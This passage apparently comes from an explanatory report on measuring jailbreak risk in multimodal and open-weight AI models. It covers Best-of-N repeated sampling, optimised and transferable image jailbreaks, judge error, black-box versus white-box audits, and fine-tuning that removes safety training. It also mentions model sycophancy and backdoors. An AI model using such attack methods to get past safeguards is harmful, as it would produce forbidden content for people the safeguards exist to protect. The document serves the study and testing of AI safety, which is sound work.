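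The claim holds for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for GPT-5.2. Text attacks had the higher average on eight of the ten models, and on the other exception, Llama 4 Maverick, the average for image attacks was less than a point higher. None of the models resisted text jailbreaks in general, since the best text attack succeeded at least 74% of the time on every model.

These averages can't settle the question, because nobody matched the two sets of attacks and each average depends on which attacks the researchers included. Ten of the text attacks never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, and leaving them out would raise its text average from 11.4% to 18.6%. Leaving out MML, the attack that disguises the text in a picture, would lower its image average from 19.2% to 12.3%. MML succeeded only 4.5% of the time on GPT-5.2.

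The text attacks also had an advantage, because seven of them use conversations of several turns, in some cases with several programs cooperating, whereas all nine image attacks take a single turn. Dropping those seven lowers the text average to 23.4% on GPT-5.2 and 7.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, so longer conversations don't explain the difference between the two models.

OpenRT defines success much more strictly than Appen's study does. In OpenRT, a language model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack succeeds only if the answer gets a 5, for full compliance. An answer with "explicitly violating content" that stops short of full compliance gets a 4, so the attack counts as a failure. In Appen's study, a 2 was enough. Comparing GPT-5's 27% with GPT-5.2's 14.9% would therefore mostly compare the two thresholds, so the lower figure is weak evidence that OpenAI improved its safeguards.

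### How many tries an attack gets

Most models add some randomness when they choose their words, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 2% chance of success per try has a 5.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 3 tries and an 87% chance in 100. If one tester allowed an image attack 100 tries and another allowed a text attack 3, they would report a gap of 81 points between the modalities even if both attacks had the same 2% chance per try.

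Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison like this in published work on text attacks. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For the first figure, a request counted as a success if at least one of 392 answers was forbidden, while the second was based on one answer per request. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

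They then tested 160 requests from another study without any jailbreak, putting each one to a version of Llama 2 fifty times with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as forbidden. In the original study, most of the sophisticated jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anybody who proposes a new attack should show that it beats simply repeating the request.

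Some of that 83% may not have been harmful, because the requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the set's political category against OpenAI's policy and found only one that would clearly violate it if answered. Many people would also consider one of Appen's sample prompts legitimate. It asks for a political meme to be turned into a longer paragraph that might persuade a friend. If one modality's test set contains more requests like these, its success rate will be higher for reasons unrelated to the modality.

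The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose a tester tries 100 requests once each and two succeed. If every request had a 2% chance per try, about 87 would succeed at least once in 100 tries. If half had a 4% chance and the rest had none, about 49 would. If two always worked and the others never did, only two would. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports results closer to the last case. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. A tester who wants to know the success rate after 100 tries therefore has to make all 100, or at least measure how much the chance of success varies between requests.

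### Best-of-N and repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of repetition across modalities, presented 159 harmful requests as text, as pictures of text and as human speech. A program kept resending each request with small random changes until an answer broke the rules or the program reached its limit on attempts. People reviewed every answer that the automatic judge flagged. This matters more than usual here, because even a judge with a low rate of false alarms will eventually wrongly flag an answer if it sees thousands of them.

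Success grew with the number of tries for text, image and audio attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time with one unchanged request, 41% with 100 randomly varied tries and 78% with 10,000. The random changes also helped. With speech, 500 varied tries succeeded three times as often as 500 identical ones on GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve described the growth well:

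−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here, ASR is a fraction, N is the number of tries, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model. As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The researchers used the first 1,000 tries to predict the rate after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, the name for a curve of this shape. Averaging over requests with different chances of success can produce a similar curve, so the fit may reflect the mixture of requests more than how models fail. The forecasts were still fairly accurate over the range that Hughes and colleagues tested. Extending the curve to conclude that every request will eventually succeed is much riskier, because a request with no chance of success will fail however often somebody repeats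 it.

With an equal number of tries, text attacks were more successful than image or speech attacks in some comparisons and less successful in others. After 7,200 tries on GPT-4o, the success rate was 87% for text attacks and 56% for image attacks. Image attacks were also less successful than text attacks on the other models. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate for speech attacks was 10 percentage points higher than for text attacks.

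However, giving each attack the same number of tries doesn't make the attacks equally strong. The program altered the letters of the typed requests, the appearance of the pictures and the sound of the recordings, and no common scale exists for comparing the size of these changes. The researchers also sent pictures to GPT-4o at a low-resolution setting, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from difficulty reading them.

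### Unread requests and uneven judges

A model can look safe because it can't read a picture, as LLaVA-1.5 did with MML, and this can reverse a comparison between text and image attacks. Suppose a tester types 100 requests and 20 succeed. When the tester sends the same requests as pictures, 16 succeed, so the model seems slightly safer against pictures. But if the model could read only 40 of the pictures, 16 of the 40 requests it understood succeeded, or 40%, compared with 20% of the typed requests.

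The tester can find out by asking the model what each picture says before scoring the attack, much as ARENA asked its targets to describe each recording. The fair comparison for the 40% is with the typed versions of the same 40 requests, not with the 20%, since the readable requests may have been shorter or simpler than the rest. The 16% and the 40% are both worth reporting, because the 16% measures the risk today and the 40% gives a better idea of what might happen when a later version learns to read the other 60.

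Judges can create a gap as well. With an imperfect judge, the expected result is:

measured rate = share of forbidden answers caught × true rate + share of acceptable answers flagged × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give forbidden answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates of forbidden answers are still 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of the first system's forbidden answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its acceptable ones, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second system.

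The same could happen when comparing two modalities on a single model. Answers to pictures often begin by describing the picture, and a judge might mistake a description of something dangerous for help with it. The remedy is to have people check a sample of answers from each modality separately. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because it was identical for both systems in the example.

### Moving one attack between modalities

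It is more convincing to measure the gap by keeping the content fixed and changing only the format. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) describes a test with 520 harmful requests in each format, written to keep the meaning the same. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the requests in a single modality, but only about 75% of those that combined text with an image or a video. Another open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, refused about 50% of the combined requests.

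This is good evidence for a gap slightly different from the one in the original argument. Qwen's refusals held up in each modality alone but weakened when the model had to combine two inputs. As with the photo of the locked cabinet, a tester who tried only typed questions and photographed ones would miss this weakness. The result may overstate the danger, because an answer that isn't a refusal can be a confused description of the picture rather than harmful help.

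This, together with Appen's results and those of Hughes and colleagues, makes the general claim hard to defend. Pictures and sound sometimes make a model much easier to break, sometimes make no difference and sometimes make it refuse more. The effect can even reverse between versions of the same model, so testers have to measure it for each one.

The wording of an attack may matter more than its modality. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) compares attacks on five multimodal models. Plain harmful requests had low success rates in both text and audio, and text jailbreaks had the highest average success rate. Text jailbreaks converted to speech did about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. Researchers who develop a new audio attack should therefore compare it with an existing text jailbreak converted to speech, because even a high success rate may come mostly from the attack's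 wording.

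## What can be learned by querying a closed model

Most testers of closed models have only black-box access. This lets them show that a failure exists, since a single forbidden answer proves it. They can also estimate how often a chosen kind of input causes a failure, and compare products in the form people use.

A tester can compare two apps without knowing which model either one uses. Suppose two museums offer rival apps, and a tester sends both the same 200 requests. App A fails on 12 requests and app B on 20. Both fail on 10 of these, so only A fails on 2 and only B fails on 10. If the apps were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so B is probably worse at requests of this kind. But the result applies to the apps as a whole, and B might have the better model behind a weaker filter.

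*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper about the evidence auditors need, argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such access gives auditors concrete evidence about the system, lets them devise new inputs, and works regardless of how the model works internally. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. This is true only if the tester gets the same version, hidden instructions and filters as other users, which is hard to check from outside.

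Queries alone can't prove that a model has no failures, show what caused the ones a tester finds, or reveal how badly the model could behave in the worst case.

### How much a clean result proves

If each request has a chance p of causing a failure, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

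p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tester sends 300 requests and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because at any rate above 0.99%, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For n requests without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, so showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 requests without a failure.

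A judge that misses failures weakens the bound on the failure rate. If a judge with 24% recall, as NudeNet had on GPT-Image-2, flagged none of 300 pictures, the tester could say only that the true failure rate was below about 4%.

The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the 300 requests are a random sample of what visitors asked last month, the result applies to similar visitors, but not to somebody who spends an evening trying to get the treasure-hunt answers. A tester who sends 300 rewordings of one question learns little about other questions, because the rewordings are likely to succeed or fail together.

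*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without further assumptions. Here the assumption is random sampling, and an attacker has no reason to sample at random. In the OpenRT tests by Wang and colleagues, a multi-turn attack called RedQueen succeeded 1.5% of the time on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, while X-Teaming succeeded 90.5% of the time. A tester who had tried only RedQueen might have called the model safe. Even 90.5% is only the worst result anybody has found so far, and a better attack could succeed more often.

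### Four possible causes of one refusal

Suppose a visitor writes "How do I open this cabinet without the key?" on a card, photographs it and types "Please answer the question on the card." The app replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." An input filter may have blocked the photo before it reached the model, or the model may have read the card and refused. The model may also have written a forbidden answer that an output filter blocked, or failed to read the handwriting and given a stock reply.

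The tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Three control queries help:

1. Send the same photo and ask what colour the card is.
2. Send the same photo and ask the app to copy out the words.
3. Repeat the original request with a harmless card in the same handwriting and light, such as "How do I get to the café without using the stairs?"

If only one cause is at work, the tester should see roughly this:

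| Cause of the refusal | Colour of the card | Words on the card | Harmless card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocks the photo | Declined | Declined | Answered |
| Model refuses the request | Answered | Copied correctly | Answered |
| Output filter blocks the answer | Answered | Copied correctly | Answered |
| Model can't read the card | Answered | Wrong or missing | Wrong or missing |

The controls let a tester identify a blocked photo or an unreadable card, but a refusal by the model still looks the same as a blocked answer. Sending the original request twenty times may help distinguish them, because filters often return a fixed message while a model tends to vary its wording. If part of an answer appears and then vanishes, an output filter probably removed it. Some interfaces may also return a code when a filter acts.

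None of these clues is conclusive, because a model can learn a stock refusal, as GPT-4o apparently did in Appen's tests. An input filter might also examine the photo and text together, allowing the question about colour but blocking the original request, which would look just like a refusal by the model. If a filter blocks the photo every time, outsiders can't tell whether the model would have refused as well. Asking the app for its reasons isn't conclusive either, since Casper and colleagues report that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions.

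Knowing why the model didn't answer helps predict whether a later version or another app will. If the model couldn't read the card, a later version may read it and answer. If an input filter blocked the photo, another app that uses the same model without the filter may answer today.

Researchers sometimes name a cause that their queries can't establish. Yang and colleagues attribute the success of their mixed recordings on Gemini 2.5 Pro particularly to safeguards that check only text. But for two of their three kinds of recording, Gemini may not have detected the harmful part. For a similar reason, White Circle's retest did not establish why newer image generators failed more often.

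### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues conclude that close scrutiny requires access to a model's internals and to information about how its developer built it. One reason they give is that nobody can test every possible input. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model.

This argument is hard to dispute, although white-box searches also miss failures, as Carlini and colleagues' text attacks on GPT-2 did. It is stronger for images, because gradient-based searches work much better on pixels than on words.

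Casper and colleagues add that black-box testers can't study the parts of a system separately, as the refused card illustrates. They also argue that results depend heavily on the tester's choice of questions. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the tester sends them to the developer's servers.

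Even when a tester finds a real failure, the developer may learn little about how to fix it. The obvious fix, training the model on the inputs that caused the failure, may not stop similar inputs from causing it again. An auditor with access to the model's internals might trace the failure to a particular part of the model.

Casper and colleagues give sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as another example of what internal access offers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when a user claims to be conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare many pairs of answers. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal vectors. If the program can't, the model probably doesn't use that information. This would be better evidence than many similar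 answers, although a poor program might miss information that is there. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. A black-box test of the original model would show only the refusals. They also want auditors to see documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, partly so auditors can test what the developer didn't.

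However, a black-box test shows more realistically what users will encounter. A visitor to the museum can't calculate gradients through the app, and may never come across a failure that only gradients can find. Casper and colleagues reply that white-box audits find more problems even in systems that the public will only query. Attackers may also be able to do more than query the model, because weights can leak and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

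The access a tester needs depends on the question. Queries are the best way to estimate how often users currently get forbidden answers from a product, but a poor way to predict what would happen if a filter failed or the weights leaked. Casper and colleagues ask for deeper access when an audit needs more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is compatible with their view because it leaves open when an audit needs more scrutiny.

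### The security objection and partial access

Developers have reason to worry about deeper access, because an auditor with the weights could leak them, exposing trade secrets and letting other people misuse the model. When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI law in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

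They propose that auditors send their calculations to the developer's servers and receive only the results. Auditors could then use most white-box methods, including gradients and fine-tuning, without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. For work that needs unrestricted access, they could visit the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and rules on conflicts of interest, like those in financial auditing, would add protection.

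These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Casper and colleagues warn that withholding the weights may not be enough, because some internal results would let an auditor reconstruct them. Sharing a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless. They consider it an open problem to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough. They also note that auditors may have weaker incentives than employees to follow a company's security rules. But employees take knowledge with them when competitors recruit them.

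Partial access can still answer many questions. For the refused card, each addition would help with something different:

| Extra access | What the tester could find out |
|---|---|
| Records of what each filter blocked | Whether a filter stopped the photo or the answer |
| A version without filters | Whether the model itself refuses |
| Probabilities of the next words | How close the model came to answering |
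| Fine-tuning | Whether it would answer after a little more training |
| Gradients | Which small changes to the photo would make it answer |

Seeing a model's output probabilities can let a tester use far fewer queries. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of refusing each time. Twenty tries would still produce only refusals 12% of the time, and a tester who saw only the responses might conclude that the model always refuses. A tester who could see the probabilities would know after one try that it doesn't.

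Some developers already let testers query a model without its filters, as OpenAI did for red teamers testing GPT-Live-1. Testers can then distinguish the model's own refusals from blocks by the filters. They don't get gradients, though, so they learn little about images or sounds optimised against the model.

### Borrowing gradients from open models

An attack transfers when it is developed on one model, usually an open one, and succeeds on another. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective text attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models.

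In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether pictures that jailbreak one model also jailbreak others, using more than 40 open models. They optimised pictures to make a model give harmful and useful answers, then showed them to the other models. Each picture jailbroke the model it was made for after fewer than 500 rounds of optimisation. None worked on an unrelated model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

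A picture optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no other models. Optimising it took about as long as attacking a single model.

Schaeffer and colleagues got pictures optimised on one model to work on another only when the two models were closely related. In one experiment, four models began with identical parts and differed only in how much training data they received. A picture made on one of them raised the score for harmful and useful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. Pictures optimised on eight models closely related to a target usually worked on the target almost as well as possible, but they never worked on a model whose connector had gone through an extra stage of training. This suggests that the connector plays a large part in blocking transfer.

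The researchers say they don't claim transferable attacks are impossible. They had limited computing power, and other ways of optimising the pictures might have worked.

### Why pictures transfer badly

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on a simple model:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The model computes a list of numbers φ(x) from an input x, and a list of weights w turns those numbers into a score. A second model could rotate both the numbers and the weights in the same way and produce the same score as the first for every input. An attack that changes the input would then work equally well on both models, however different their internal numbers were.

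Now suppose that an attack adds a change δ directly to the internal list. It changes the first model's score by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If δ is the best attack of its size on the first model and Q is random, the effect on the second model has an average size, as a fraction of the first, of about:

√(2 ÷ (πH))

H is the length of the list. For a list of 4,096 numbers, a common length in language models, the second effect averages about 1.2% of the first and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

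Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts like a change to the internal list, because each model's connector converts pictures into vectors in its own way, whereas text attacks can transfer because words come from a shared language. In their experiments, text attacks optimised on two open multimodal models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some other models but never worked on others. When the researchers optimised the connector's output vectors instead of the pixels, the attacks transferred, which is good evidence that the connector is what stops image attacks from transferring.

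The paper describes the rotation as a simplification, because real models differ in more complicated ways. The experiments also left out models without a connector, such as Chameleon.

Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal vectors transferred consistently between retrained versions of one language model, so a closed product built on an open model may be vulnerable to attacks developed on the original. Developers would also need to restrict access to any auditing interface that accepted vectors in place of pictures, because it would let outsiders bypass the connector.

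### Later attacks that do transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, had more success. They optimised a single picture on one small open model while randomly moving, turning and resizing it, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of exact words. Patterns resembling letters appeared in the picture. The researchers think these helped it to transfer, since many models have learned to read text. They also tried the attack on three small closed models:

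| Closed model | Success without the attack | Success with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.00% | 38.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.00% | 16.00% |

The average success rate rose from 20.00% to 32.26%, so most of the successes would probably have happened without the attack. The percentages fit a set of about 50 requests, in which case the attack would have added only five to seven successes on each model. The researchers left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the companies wouldn't block them. The attack also rewords the typed request, which may account for some of the gain. On open models other than the one they attacked, the reworded request succeeded 40.79% of the time without the picture and 71.83% with it, so the picture made a large difference at least on those models.

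*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports similar results for pictures made on the open model Qwen-VL. They succeeded an average of 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rates varied widely between sets of requests. On Gemini, the rate was 58.7% for one set and 11.4% for another. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

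Slightly altered pictures can often make current closed models misread what they show. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with two pictures, for example a vase and a teapot. The attacker alters the picture of the vase slightly until several open encoders give it vectors close to the teapot's, then sends it to a closed model. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of the method succeeded 40%, 40% and 85% of the time, respectively.

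*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes another attack of this type and tests it with 1,000 image pairs on each of five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

These attacks don't show that a picture can make the same models give forbidden advice. A model breaks no rule when it misreads a vase as a teapot, and the attacker only needs to imitate a real picture that the model would normally understand. A jailbreak also has to overcome the model's training to refuse, which is probably why it transfers less well. A misread picture can still do harm, for example if a content filter mistakes a violent photo for a harmless one.

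A tester should therefore try images made on open models, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence that the closed model is robust. Every model that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked was vulnerable to images optimised with its own gradients, even though it resisted images made on unrelated models.

### A target that changes during the test

A closed model can change without its name changing, so a tester may not know that there are two versions to compare. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Ford and colleagues' more recent tests compared successive models with different names, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the change of model was obvious.

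CSET suggests measuring progress between model versions by the edit distance between the prompts that get past each one, which is the number of characters or words that differ. That works for typed attacks, but an image can change in thousands of pixels and still look the same.

Testers can check for changes during a test by sending the same set of control requests at the start and end. If 20 of 200 failed on Monday and 40 fail on Friday, something has almost certainly changed. A rise from 4 to 8 could easily be chance, so testers will often miss small changes. Where the developer offers dated versions, the tester should choose one and record its date.

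The order of the requests matters too. If a tester sends all the typed requests on Monday and all the photographed ones on Friday, they could mistake the effect of a model update on Wednesday for a modality gap. Alternating between the two formats means an update affects both about equally.

The same model can also behave differently in an app and through the developer's programming interface. The museum's app might shrink photos before sending them, which could make small handwriting unreadable. It also adds hidden instructions, which a tester using the programming interface would miss. The interface usually gives more control over settings, while the app is closer to what visitors get. Testers should report which one they used. If the app remembers earlier conversations, each test should start from a new account or a cleared history, because one refusal may make the next more likely.

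When a service uses one model to rewrite requests before they reach the image generator, as DALL-E 3's did, a harmless picture might mean that the generator resisted the request or that it received a milder one. If the service shows the rewritten request, the tester should save it with the picture. Otherwise the result applies to the rewriting model and the generator together.

### Limits and errors that distort the count

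Wang and colleagues define the black-box setting as one with strict limits on the number and speed of queries. These limits can make a thorough test slow. The repeated text attacks that Hughes and colleagues ran could require up to 1.59 million queries. At 60 queries a minute, that would take more than 18 days, long enough for the developer to update the model partway through.

A tester who hits a limit usually gets an error message instead of an answer, and carelessly written software may record the error as a failed attack. If 200 attempts produce 30 successes, 120 failures and 50 errors, the success rate is 15% when the errors are counted as failures and 20% (30 out of 150) when they are left out.

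If 30 of 200 attempts succeed and 50 end in errors, the success rate among completed attempts is 20%. That rate may be wrong, because errors don't always happen at random. Harmful answers are often long, and long answers are more likely to time out. A tester who can't repeat the lost attempts should report the number of errors and a range for the true rate, from 15% if none of them would have succeeded to 40% if all would have. Errors also make a test that finds no failures less conclusive. If 60 of 300 requests end in errors and the other 240 cause no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%, assuming the errors were random.

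OpenRT's software retries automatically when a query fails. This makes sense when the connection drops, but software that also retries when a filter blocks the request gives the attack extra chances. The tester should save every raw response, including error codes and times, so that others can check which attempts the model answered.

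## Testing models whose weights are public

The museum could also download a model and run its app on its own computers. A tester can then download the same file, which removes many of the obstacles to testing closed models.

People often call any model they can download "open source", but most such models are only open-weight. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit best known for its definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. According to InfoQ (2024), a developer has to provide three things:

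1. Data information, meaning enough detail about where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and processed them.
2. The complete code for processing the data and training the model.
3. The parameters, which include the weights.

Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to make it open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* reserves the term "Open Source weights" for weights released with their code and information about the training data. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet this condition, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Developers don't have to publish data that they can't legally share. For example, a museum that trained a model on letters still in copyright could instead describe the letters and how it handled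 them.

The methods below need only the weights. Information about the training data matters more when a tester wants to know what a model learned, such as whether it has hidden triggers.

### What the weights give a tester

A tester who has the weights can calculate gradients on the target model itself, instead of using another model's gradients and hoping that the attack transfers. This makes a large difference for image attacks, which rarely transferred between models in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

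The tester can also read the model's internal vectors as it processes an input. Gong and colleagues compared the vectors for requests given as text and as images, which gave them some evidence about why FigStep worked. With a closed model, they could only have counted how often the attack succeeded.

A tester who controls the software can make runs repeatable by fixing the random numbers. Different chips can still produce slightly different results, so the tester should record the hardware too. The version is also fixed, and two testers can confirm that they used the same weights by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.

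Running the model alone also simplifies the puzzle of the photographed card. With no filters in place, a refusal must come from the model.

Testers don't need the developer to grant them access to a model whose weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outside researchers could study the safety of a system close to the leading ones after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model. Some developers' licences still discourage even well-meant safety tests, and the largest models need expensive hardware.

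### What can happen to a model after its release

Everyone else has the same access to the model as the tester. Users can switch off any filter the developer supplies with the model and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Retraining can also weaken safeguards by accident. If the museum fine-tunes a model on its catalogue to improve its answers about vases, the model may also become more willing to answer harmful questions. The original developer's safety results then no longer apply to the museum's model.

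A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but existing copies would keep working.

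Developers are trying to make models resist retraining. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). Even several thousand steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

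A jailbreak rate for an open-weight model, such as OpenRT's for Llama 4 Maverick, describes the model as released. It is useful to a museum that plans to run the model unchanged, but it may greatly underestimate how often the model would produce harmful output after someone modified its weights.

### Image generators without their filters

The filter on a downloaded image generator is often a separate program that checks the finished picture. The user controls the computer and so decides whether the check runs.

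In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the filters blocked all but 27 of 685 forbidden pictures. If OpenAI had released the generator for download, a user could have removed the filters and received all 685, raising the share of harmful pictures from 0.9% to 22.0%.

CSET's suggestion to also test a version without safeguards is especially useful for models with public weights, because comparing the two results shows how much of the protection depends on users leaving the filter on. A stricter filter protects the users of a website that keeps it, but someone who runs the generator at home can turn it off.

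Even testing a generator without its filters doesn't cover what it can do after retraining. A generator that produces few sexual images may produce more after training on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

One study examined the technical reports for six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and HunyuanVideo. None of the reports described a test of what the model could do after tampering. Two mentioned choosing training data for safety, in at most three sentences each. The developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished tests.

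### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can estimate the risk from retraining by doing the retraining itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

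The researchers retrained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate fell to almost zero, with little loss of general ability. Then they trained it further in each field and gave it tools such as a web browser. They didn't release the resulting models.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology problems, with web browsing | 264 practice hacking puzzles, with a command line and web browsing |
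| Closed comparison model | OpenAI's o3, in a version that doesn't refuse | o3 as released |
| Open comparison models | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | None |
| Result against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Worse on every test |

Testing only the released model would have greatly underestimated its capabilities. It scored about 0% on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above 20%, the estimated score for human experts.

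In biology tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Extra training in cybersecurity did little to improve the models. Their scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

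OpenAI had classed o3 as below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models, but wouldn't substantially advance them. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the model.

### Why one attempt isn't a worst case

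OpenAI's red-team result, like any other, shows only the minimum that a capable attacker could achieve with gpt-oss, although the paper's title describes it as an estimate of worst-case risks.

The researchers list several ways in which their work may have fallen short. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, including attacking previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other studies had found that models do better when surrounding software tracks the task and divides it among several copies of the model. Such software could matter a lot in cybersecurity, where poor organisation caused many of the failures.

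The researchers also didn't put back the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their closest test compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biological data sets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, and the two models did about equally well in biology. This shows that halving those data made little difference, but the comparison didn't test what would happen if a developer removed them completely or an attacker restored everything the filters had removed.

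Attackers might also alter a model without fine-tuning it, by removing parts of the network, merging it with another model or interfering with its internal vectors. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have barely tested defences against such methods. An attacker can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers.

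Test results can also become outdated. OpenAI's attempt used 2025 methods, but the weights will remain available to people with later tools and cheaper computing. A developer can repeat the test a year later but can't withdraw the model if the results are worse.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss, which probably exaggerated its lead over the others. This strengthens the claim that the release added little, because the other models could have improved with the same retraining. It also means that the study underestimates how dangerous those models could become.

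If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a comparison with its predecessor while the total risk becomes large. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model. SecureBio's tests partly address this conflict of interest, but they covered only biology and used a retrained model that OpenAI supplied. Because the weights are public, an independent team could now repeat both the retraining and the tests.

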